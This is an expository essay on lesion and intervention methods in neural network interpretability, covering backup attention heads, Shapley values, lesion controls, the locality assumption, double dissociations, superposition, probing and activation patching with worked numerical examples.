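Ahmad and colleagues fitted such lines to 81 neurons and other directions in the four models. The slope reliably differed from zero in 68. It was negative in 52 of these, which opposed the signal, and positive in 16, which passed it on. The lines also predicted the effects of doses left out of the fitting, explaining between 65 and 91 per cent of the variation depending on the model. One neuron in Google's Gemma lowered the verdict margin by 2.1 in the intact model and raised it by 3.9 once they had reversed the signal far enough. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response, less than Rushing and Nanda's figure, perhaps because swapping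 a neuron's value for its partner's need not shrink the stream the way removing a head does. The evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, and they chose the directions because their weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsehood.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of event as a dormant backup becoming active. They studied GPT-2 Small on the task with two names. Removing three "name mover" heads, which help write the correct name, lowered the margin between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much harm as the separate removals added together. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads and froze the backups at their outputs in the intact model, the margin fell by a further 0.57,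 so the backups' response supported the behaviour.

The backups contributed 0.57 before any damage, so they were already active. Their contribution rose step by step as more of the main heads were removed, which fits a proportional response at least as well as a switch. On the same model, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. Under either description, removing one head at a time underestimates the main heads' contribution.

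*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information, one by one, the backup response grew and the strength of the heads that suppress copying fell almost to zero. The backup heads didn't respond in the same way when the researchers removed only their direct input from the retrieval heads, so the signal that changes a backup head's activity must also reach it by indirect routes.

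A group of parts can also withstand single lesions without compensating. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined models that read images, in cases where a picture conflicts with what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads favoured the learned answer. Of the answers that changed when the researchers removed all 21, 85.5 per cent did not change when they removed any one head alone. Yet single removals lowered the margin by between 0.2 and 1.7. If ten heads each add 0.5 to a margin of 3, removing one will not change the answer but removing all ten will, even if none of them responds to the loss of another. Measuring the margin as well as the answer distinguishes this case from true compensation. In PaliGemma 3B, by contrast, one head accounted for 60.3 per cent of the group's effect.

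### Lesions in combination

Testing every combination of lesions reveals backups, but it gives a long list of scores instead of one number for each part. The *Shapley value*, from the mathematics of cooperative games, turns the list into a fair division of credit. Imagine starting with every part removed and restoring the parts one at a time in some order. Each part's credit is the rise in the score when it returns, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders:

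$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\big]$$

$N$ is the number of parts, $P_i$ is the set of parts restored before part $i$, and $v$ is the score when only the parts in a given set are working.

In the example with a backup, the two parts can be restored in two orders. In either order, the part restored first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each part's Shapley value is therefore (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, so the method finds both parts that single lesions missed. The two values add up to the intact output of 1, as Shapley values always do.

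The Shapley value also gives half the credit to a backup part that outputs nothing in normal use. One of its axioms requires equal credit for interchangeable parts, and the main part and its backup have identical effects in every combination of removals. A Shapley value measures a part's contribution averaged over many damaged versions of the network, most of which never occur in practice. To learn that the main part produces the output in the intact network, a researcher has to look at the activations or freeze the backup.

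*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* uses an orchestra to explain the values. When one string player is missing, the others usually cover, so each string player gets a small value, but the section's total can be large. A player who introduces mistakes gets a negative value. The method gives each player one number for the whole performance, so it can't show when each player mattered.

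Fakhar and Hilgetag's Space Invaders network, which has a single hidden unit, shows how misleading single lesions can be. The intact network scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random play. Silencing the hidden unit hardly changed the score, but cutting the unit's connection to itself did more harm than cutting any of the other ten connections. This connection cancels the harmful input described earlier. Cutting it leaves that input unopposed, while silencing the unit removes both. When Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, the hidden unit ranked first, and the input unit that sends the harmful signal had a negative value.

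The Transmitter's *Not playing around* uses this study to argue that researchers should test methods on tiny networks before applying them to large ones. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied the study's method to a large network, Mixtral 8×7B. This language model has 56 billion weights by their count and 256 experts, eight in each of 32 layers. These experts can be combined in about 10⁷⁷ ways, so the method has to sample the combinations.

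Experts in the early layers mattered for arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities, while later experts were more specialised. Removing one expert in the first layer lowered average accuracy by 16 per cent from 87.8, but removing the other seven in that layer together made little difference.

Dixit and colleagues then ranked the experts by their contribution to arithmetic and tested the model on the GSM8K word problems, of which it normally solved about 65 per cent. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by only 14 per cent, about as much as removing one expert from the top of the ranking. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. These results confirm that the ranking identifies experts the model needs, but they don't show that the top 40 are specific to arithmetic, because the early experts mattered for every task.

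They also found that training affects how many neurons a network relies on. In small networks that recognise handwritten digits, a penalty on large weights made the networks rely on a few of their 200 hidden neurons. Removing the 40 most important neurons reduced those networks to guessing, while networks trained without the penalty still got half the digits right. Networks that perform equally well can therefore respond very differently to the same lesion.

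### Controls for a lesion experiment

A researcher who finds a deficit after damaging part of a network needs to rule out several explanations:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Damage random parts of the same size | Any lesion of this size would lower the score |
| Make a random change to the weights with the same norm | Any change this large would lower the score |
| Repeat the lesion with several replacement values | The inserted value caused the deficit |
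| Test unrelated tasks | The whole model has broken down |
| Restore the part, or freeze the parts after it | The loss, or the lack of one, came from elsewhere |

Removing random parts is often too weak a control, because most parts of a large model matter little for any one task. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control. They drew 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth in the network, in the harm caused by removing them and in the size of the resulting change in the model's output. They then tested whether removing each group identified the known backup heads, measured as the chance that a true backup ranked above another head, where guessing gives 0.5. The name movers scored 0.94 and the matched groups averaged 0.40, so the result depended on which heads they removed rather than on how much harm this did.

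The *norm* of a weight matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Equal percentages of damage can change the matrix by different amounts. Shrinking every weight by 30 per cent changes the matrix by 30 per cent of its norm, but zeroing a random 30 per cent of the weights changes it by about 55 per cent, because this removes about 30 per cent of the sum of squares. Zeroing a random 9 per cent of the weights would match the shrinking. The experiment on the largest singular values in Llama included a control of this kind, with random changes as large as the complete removal.

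Matching the norm is still not enough, because a large weight need not have a large effect. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* breaks a one-layer model down into the direct links between its inputs, internal features and outputs. The strongest link from the token "IN" to any output was to "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training text. This link affected the model's predictions about a thousandth as much as the most effective links from the same token, and it made them slightly worse. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of all links raised the loss by only 0.01. A random change can therefore have the right norm but fall mostly on links that have little effect, so a fair comparison should also match the change in the model's output.

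Using several replacement values matters because any one of them can give a misleading result. In the example with the backup, the main part always outputs 1, so its average is also 1. Replacing both parts with their averages leaves the output at 1, and the researcher would conclude that the network needs neither. Zeroing both reveals the dependence. But zeroing can also cause a deficit because the zero itself is abnormal, which is more likely when a unit's usual values are far from zero. If the deficit appears with zero, the average and values from other inputs, the inserted value is much less likely to be the cause.

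To check the effect on unrelated tasks, Gong and colleagues measured how much their lesions changed the model's predictions on ordinary text. Removing the name movers and the eight heads their method selected changed those predictions by 0.14, on a scale where 0 means no change. Removing the name movers and eight random heads gave 0.24, and the next eight heads in their own ranking gave 0.86. The last lesion would also have disrupted the task with names, but partly by disrupting the model's predictions in general.

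Restoring one part's normal activation while the rest of the model stays damaged is more informative than reloading the original weights, which shows only that the software works. Li and Janson did this with GPT-2 XL, on facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Replacing the subject's tokens with the best constant lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6 to 8.7 per cent. Restoring the normal outputs of attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability. When they hid the subject with random noise instead, no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2 per cent. The measured importance of a part therefore depends on the type of damage, even in a restoration experiment.

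Restoration shows that a part is enough to bring an ability back, given what else still works, but not that the intact network uses that part. With both parts of the example removed, restoring either one returns the output to 1. Freezing one part while removing the other distinguishes them. Holding the backup at its normal value of 0 and removing the main part reduces the output to 0, while holding the main part at 1 and removing the backup leaves the output unchanged.

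## What a lost ability says about what a part represents

If a lesion passes all of these controls, the researcher can say that the part contributes to the ability in this network. The claims that the part is used only for that ability and that it represents something about the ability each need their own evidence.

### Three claims about a part

A car won't drive without a fuel pump, so the pump is necessary for driving. The heater soon goes cold too, so the pump isn't specific to driving. The pump also doesn't represent anything. The fuel gauge represents the amount of petrol in the tank, but the engine runs as before without it. So we can't infer whether a part represents something from whether it is necessary.

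| Claim about a part | What would establish it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The ability needs it | The ability fails without the part, whatever value replaces its output | A backup hides the loss |
| Only this ability uses it | Other abilities of equal difficulty survive the same damage | Nobody tested the other abilities that need it |
| It represents a feature | Its activity tracks the feature, steers behaviour accordingly and can be wrong | The activity tracks the feature, but nothing later in the network uses it |

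It is hard to prove that a part serves only one ability, because that requires ruling out every other ability. Suppose a part serves 5 of a model's 100 abilities. A researcher finds one of the five, then tests ten of the other 99 at random. There is about a 65 per cent chance that the ten include none of the remaining four, so the part would probably look specific to the first ability.

In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner take three criteria for representation from mainstream philosophical theories. A pattern of activity must carry information about a feature, it must influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and the system must be able to misrepresent the feature.

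In a sentence that begins "The key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular. Suppose a unit is normally at −1 when the subject is singular and at +1 when it is plural, and that pushing it to +1 makes the model write "are". If the plural "cabinets" sometimes drives the unit to +1 by mistake, the unit misrepresents the subject as plural, and this causes the model to write "The key to the cabinets are".

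Zeroing the unit shows only whether it influences behaviour. If the model then chooses the wrong verb, the unit might have represented whether the subject was singular or plural, or it might have done something necessary for producing any verb.

### The radio that howls

In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, recorded in 2006, the British psychologist Richard Gregory points out that a radio may howl when someone removes a part, but that this doesn't make the part a howl suppressor. Without the part, the radio is a "modified total system" in which every remaining part works differently because its surroundings have changed. Gregory says he made this argument in his first paper, at an early meeting on what became artificial intelligence.

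Invented numbers show how a howl can arise. Suppose an amplifier in the radio makes a signal 20 times as strong, and a fiftieth of its output leaks back to its input. Each trip round the loop multiplies the signal by 0.4, so it dies away. If removing a part that steadies the power supply raises the leak to a fifteenth, each trip multiplies the signal by 1.33. After ten trips the signal is about 18 times as strong, and the undamaged amplifier produces a howl.

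Damaged language models show something similar. The models that Roll and colleagues lesioned often fell into repetition loops, but this doesn't mean that the missing weights existed to prevent loops. A model that has lost much of its information about the context may simply keep making the same prediction.

Some parts could still be suppressors, as they would be if two brain areas inhibited each other. Gregory argued only that the symptom can't establish whether a part is one. He also accepted that vision and memory broadly have their own places in the brain. He objected to deducing what each piece does by removing it, and he thought brain scans had the same problem, since a region that becomes more active is still interacting with all the others.

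### Damage whose effects spread

When neuropsychologists use a lost ability to infer what the damaged part represented, they generally assume that the undamaged components of the mind go on working as they did before the injury. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, calls this the *locality* assumption and argues that it is probably wrong in general.

One of her three test cases is the selective loss of knowledge about living things. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how such a loss could arise from damage that has nothing to do with living things as a category. Each item has ten features, some visual ("has stripes") and some functional ("used for cutting"). A feature stays active only if at least five other features of the same item are active too. The lesion destroys three-quarters of the visual features:

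| | Visual features | Functional features | Features left after the lesion | Support for each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 8 | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 others | All fall silent |
| Tool | 4 | 6 | 1 + 6 = 7 | 6 others | All seven stay active |

The patient loses all knowledge of animals, including functional facts that the lesion did not directly damage, and keeps most of what they knew about tools. Without the locality assumption, damage to visual features alone is enough to explain this pattern. Under that assumption, the obvious conclusion is that the brain has a separate store for animals.

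Farah's other two cases are difficulty disengaging visual attention from a place and the loss of conscious face recognition. She argues that in all three, researchers reach more plausible conclusions about the healthy mind if they drop the locality assumption and assume instead that processing is graded, distributed and interactive.

One critical reply, *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), agrees that locality is doubtful and says many neuropsychologists already thought so. But it rejects the inference from this to *distributed* representations, in which many units together represent each thing. The animal example supports this reply. Each unit in it represents a single feature that anyone can name, yet damage still spreads because the units depend on one another.

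Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, asked how Farah's computer models violate locality at all. The answer depends on what "work as before" means. In the animal example, the surviving units apply the same rule after the lesion as before, and only their input has changed. The example therefore respects locality if the assumption is that the units' rules stay the same, but violates it if the assumption is that their outputs do. The same is true of a trained network with fixed weights after a lesion.

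The outputs matter more for inferring a part's role from a deficit, because the deficit is a change in outputs. A researcher who drops the locality assumption also needs a model of how the parts interact, and the conclusion is only as good as that model. If the tools in the example had been the items with eight visual features, the same lesion would have destroyed performance on tools. Guest and colleagues found a real case in which changing the training items reversed which category suffered more from the same damage.

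### Three video games on one chip

Nobody understands the brain's organisation well enough to check these inferences against it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. It was the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out all its wiring and built an accurate simulation with 3,510 transistors.

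Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time from the simulation and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three. If the counts cover the whole chip, that leaves 385 transistors, about 11 per cent, whose loss stopped only one or two games.

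Some of these stopped only one game. A researcher could report a set of Donkey Kong transistors that are necessary for that game and seem specific to it. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding two digits, and which games need a given function depends on how the programmers happened to write them. Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that uses a certain instruction while starting up. A transistor that handles the instruction would look specific to Donkey Kong, but a fourth game that used the instruction would also fail without that transistor.

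Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the chip has no plasticity and far less redundancy and specialisation than a large mammal's brain. The low redundancy probably explains why 44 per cent of its transistors are indispensable for every game. Large language models tolerate damage much better; Millière and Buckner cite several studies in which many attention heads could be switched off with little visible effect. So the transistor counts don't carry over to other systems, but the error in reasoning does, because it depends only on the behaviours being far more complex than the parts.

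Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. Their experiment is therefore as much an argument for simpler tests as an argument against lesions. Finding the transistors necessary for addition could lead a researcher to the adder, but almost half the chip's transistors were necessary for running Donkey Kong. The same advice applies to language models, where a benchmark of word problems is closer to a video game than to a single operation.

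### Two tasks that share one supply

A part can also matter to a task by supplying something that has no content at all. Suppose two tasks both depend on one gain, $g$, which is normally 1:

$$A = \max(0,\; 1.5g - 1), \qquad B = \max(0,\; 1.5g - 0.2)$$

| $g$ | Output of task A | Output of task B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

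At $g = 0.6$, task A has failed completely, while task B still has more than half its output. Task A failed because it started closer to its threshold, even though it lost only 0.5 and task B lost 0.6. Resource artefacts arise in this way. If a task counts as passed whenever its output is above 0.1, the damage appears to have abolished A and spared B, which makes the source of $g$ look like a module for task A.

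Boosting the part doesn't correct the mistake. Raising $g$ from 1 to 1.2 increases A's output by 60 per cent and B's by 23 per cent, so a researcher who both shrank and boosted the part would get two misleading results that agree.

Recording would quickly reveal the error, because $g$ has the same value on every input and so can't carry information about any of them. Swapping would reveal it too, because replacing $g$ on one input with its value from another would change nothing. If the part had held the content of task A, the swap would have changed A's answer to the one for the other input.

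A drug that abolishes a mental ability shows that the ability depends on the drug's target, but not that the target represents anything the ability is about. In the Stroop networks of Cohen and Servan-Schreiber, the context units held the instruction to name the colour. Lowering the gain of those units impaired colour naming, and deleting them would have impaired it too. The units' activations represent the instruction, but their gain does not, because, like $g$, it has the same value whether the instruction is to name the colour or to read the word.

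### From double dissociation to separate modules

Neuropsychologists have long used double dissociations to avoid this kind of error, because if two tasks draw on one supply and differ only in how much they need, the same task will always fail first. Reading disorders are the standard example. KT, a patient with surface dyslexia, read made-up words perfectly but struggled with irregular ones. WB, another patient Bullinaria discusses, read 90 per cent of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones. Some theorists concluded that the brain has one module for reading aloud that applies pronunciation rules and another that looks up whole words.

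Even if two modules exist, the pattern does not show how they are arranged. Bullinaria notes that other theorists explained the same patients with modules that work one after another instead of side by side. Network models also began to make a rule module that can't read irregular words look contrived, because a network trained on all words learns the irregular ones along with the regular ones.

Bullinaria reports that Dunn and Kirsner showed in 1988 that the inference from a double dissociation to separate modules cannot be justified in general. One underlying quantity can help one task and harm another. Suppose a test has two parts. In one, people must press a button when they hear a faint tone, and in the other they must not press it when there is no tone. Two patients differ only in how ready they are to press. A patient who presses 90 per cent of the time, tone or no tone, scores 90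 on the first part and 10 on the second. A patient who presses 10 per cent of the time scores 10 and 90. Each patient beats the other on one part, so the scores form a double dissociation even though the patients differ in only one quantity.

Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking instead for a *reversed association*, in which scores on two tasks rise together across some comparisons and move in opposite directions across others. A third patient who scored 5 on both parts of the button test would complete such a pattern. No single level of readiness to press gives those scores, so at least two quantities must be involved. They could be readiness and alertness, however, so even this result would not show that each task has its own module.

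Bullinaria also repeats a list from Shallice of systems without modules that can produce dissociations when damaged. The clearest example is a map such as the visual cortex, where neighbouring patches of tissue correspond to neighbouring places in the field of view. One lesion can blind a person to the upper left of the field, and a different lesion can blind a person to the lower right. This is a double dissociation, although the map has no natural boundary between the two areas.

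Selective reporting can also produce a false double dissociation. Suppose all patients with a certain disease have the same underlying impairment in two tasks, and chance differences between their two scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Among 1,000 patients, about 23 will do better on the first task by more than 20 points, and about 23 will do better on the second by more than 20 points. Anyone who publishes only the most extreme cases will appear to have found a double dissociation. Researchers who damage networks can avoid this by reporting every lesion they made.

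### Plaut's network

David Plaut applied this argument in his 1995 paper "Double Dissociation Without Modularity", in which he tried to explain why two patients had opposite difficulties with reading. CAV read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete words correctly, while PW read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete words correctly.

The network extended one that Hinton and Shallice had built to model deep dyslexia. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with intermediate layers and clean-up layers of 10 units each. Plaut used a version trained on 40 words, in which concrete words had more active features of meaning than abstract words. When he cut connections from the letter units to the first intermediate layer, the network lost mostly abstract words. When he cut connections to the clean-up units for meaning,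 it lost mostly concrete words.

In Bullinaria's explanation, the rich meanings of concrete words make more use of the clean-up units, while the sparse meanings of abstract words depend more on the direct connections. Suppose each kind of word needs 0.75 units of support to be read and normally gets 1 unit, divided between the two sites in different proportions:

| | Abstract word | Concrete word |
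|---|---|---|
| Support from direct connections | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Support from clean-up units | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total after losing half the direct connections | 0.6 (fails) | 0.8 (read) |
| Total after losing half the clean-up units | 0.9 (read) | 0.7 (fails) |

Both kinds of word use both sites, and each site still produces its own selective deficit.

Bullinaria had argued that double dissociations mostly disappear in large networks whose processing is fully distributed, so Plaut's result looked like a counterexample. Bullinaria replied that the two lesion sites already played different roles before the damage, and that the only remaining disagreement was whether to call them modules. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a module as innate, hard-wired and closed to outside information, while the psychologist Max Coltheart required none of these properties. Bullinaria suggested that modellers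 would avoid confusion by dropping the word.

The reply is fair, but it weakens the conclusion. If "module" means only a site that some words use more than others do, a double dissociation can be evidence for modules. The original inference was much stronger: that one mechanism handles abstract words and another handles concrete ones. Plaut's network has no such separate mechanisms. Its intermediate layers are small enough for the chance effects that Bullinaria warned about elsewhere, but chance is an unlikely cause because a general difference in the words' meanings explains the direction of both deficits.

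### Necessary for everything in a language model

Language models contain extreme examples of parts that are necessary for an ability without being specific to it. Qin and colleagues had to silence at least three neurons to wreck a model, but removing a single weight, called a *super weight*, is enough to leave a model unable to write sensible text. If we inferred what a part represents from what is lost without it, as in the Donkey Kong transistor example, we would conclude that this weight represents grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge.

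Normalisation may explain the collapse, as it may for the critical neurons of Qin and colleagues. Suppose the residual stream holds (20, 1, 0.5), where a single weight supplies the 20 and the two small numbers carry everything specific to the current text. Dividing by the root mean square, 11.6, turns the small numbers into 0.09 and 0.04. Without the weight, the stream is (0, 1, 0.5), its root mean square is 0.65, and the small numbers become 1.55 and 0.77. The next layer then receives the information about the text at 18 times its usual size, although removing the weight did not change that information.

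A large number that is the same on every text would be like $g$, in that every ability would depend on it but it would have no content. If it varied from text to text, it might also carry information, and only recordings could distinguish the two cases. The weight can't hold information about the current text, because it doesn't change with the text.

Less extreme lesions have a different problem. Millière and Buckner explain that single neurons in a network often respond to several unrelated features, and that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement called *superposition*. For example, two units can hold three features in directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The network reads off a feature by multiplying the state by its direction, which gives 1 when that feature is present:

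| | Reading for feature 1 | Reading for feature 2 | Reading for feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both units working | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit X zeroed | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Unit Y zeroed | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each column gives the reading when only that feature is present. Zeroing unit X abolishes feature 1 and mostly spares the others. Zeroing unit Y spares feature 1 but impairs features 2 and 3, which also become impossible to tell apart because both leave the state at (−0.5, 0). Together, the two lesions produce a double dissociation between feature 1 and the other two, even though the network treats all three alike. If training had happened to place the three directions at another angle, the same lesions would have given a different pattern.

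### Present in the activations but unused

Conversely, a researcher can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. The usual way to find it is with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text, such as whether a noun is plural, from the network's activations. High accuracy shows that the information is there. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

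*Amnesic probing* tests whether a model uses a property by deleting the property and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. One way to delete it is *iterative nullspace projection*, which Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020. To delete grammatical number, for example, the researcher trains a linear probe to find a direction in the activations that separates singular from plural, then removes the activations' component along that direction so that the probe always gives the same answer. A new probe trained on the altered activations may find another direction that separates singular from plural, so the researcher repeats the process until no linear probe can find the property.

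Suppose an activation consists of three numbers. The first is +1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, the second is a fainter copy at +0.3 and −0.3, and the third holds something about the noun's meaning. A probe that relies on the first number has perfect accuracy. Three models could then respond differently to the deletion:

| What the model uses for its answer | After removing the first number | After removing the first two numbers |
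|---|---|---|
| The first number | Answer affected | Answer affected |
| The second number | Answer unchanged | Answer affected |
| The third number | Answer unchanged | Answer unchanged |

In the last model, researchers can read the noun's number from the activations, but deleting it changes nothing. The middle row shows why the procedure has to be repeated, because a researcher who stopped after one round would wrongly conclude that the model didn't use grammatical number.

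An unchanged answer after the full procedure is only limited evidence that the model doesn't use the property, because the method removes only what a linear probe can find. If a noun is plural when two activations have the same sign and singular when they have opposite signs, no linear probe can separate the two classes, but a later layer can. The model may also recover the property from other words in the sentence. A changed answer is ambiguous too, because flattening many directions can remove other information. Researchers therefore need to compare the result with the effect of removing equally many random directions.

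### Recording, substitution and mechanism

Unlike a lesion, recording shows whether a part's activity varies with the feature, which rules out constant supplies such as $g$. But recording alone brings back the problem of the ripples in the pond. Besides making lesions, Jonas and Kording analysed the activity of individual transistors and of the whole chip. They found interesting structure in the data, but it did not amount to a description of how the processor works.

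Targeted substitution is a much stronger test because it predicts a particular wrong answer. In *activation patching*, as Millière and Buckner describe it, the researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", the component carries information that makes the difference between the two answers. General damage could change the answer to almost any of the tens of thousands of tokens in the model's vocabulary, so it is very unlikely to cause a shift to exactly "Paris".

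The result doesn't show whether the component represents the country or the answer, since a component near the output might just hold "Paris". Inserting the same saved activation into "The main language of Germany is" would help distinguish the two. A component that holds the country should change the answer to "French", while one that holds the capital should not. Substitutions can also push a network into states it never reaches by itself, so the earlier warnings about abnormal activity apply to them too.

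Probes can guide a substitution when no suitable pair of sentences exists. In 2021, Ravfogel and colleagues used them to test whether BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, uses the boundaries of relative clauses to make verbs agree with their subjects. In "The keys that the man holds are old", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", outside the clause, and not with "man", inside it. They trained probes to detect whether a word is inside a relative clause, then altered the activation for the missing verb so that the probes would classify it as inside or outside. If the model uses the boundary as grammar requires, changing the activation to "inside" should cause more agreement errors and changing it to "outside" should cause fewer. Changing the information in both directions tests how the rest of the network uses it, whereas deleting it could show only that it matters.

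The strongest evidence for what a part represents is an account of the steps from input to output that predicts what will happen in untested cases. Induction heads are the best-known example in language models. Given "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head finds the first "cat", attends to the token after it and raises the probability of "sat". Since these steps don't depend on which words are involved, the head should also be able to continue a repeated sequence of invented words. Lesioning the head should make the model worse at continuing repeated text and have much less effect on text without repetition.

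Knowing the mechanism can explain deficits that would otherwise look strange. The adder in the MOS 6502 works on binary numbers, with a circuit for each column that produces a sum and a carry for the next column. Suppose a lesion disables every carry. The chip still gets 2 + 1 right, because 10 plus 01 is 11 and no column produces a carry. But it gets 2 for 3 + 1, and 4 for 5 + 1. The damaged chip can add 1 correctly to even numbers but not to odd ones. Without the circuit diagram, a researcher might wrongly infer that the damaged part represents odd numbers.
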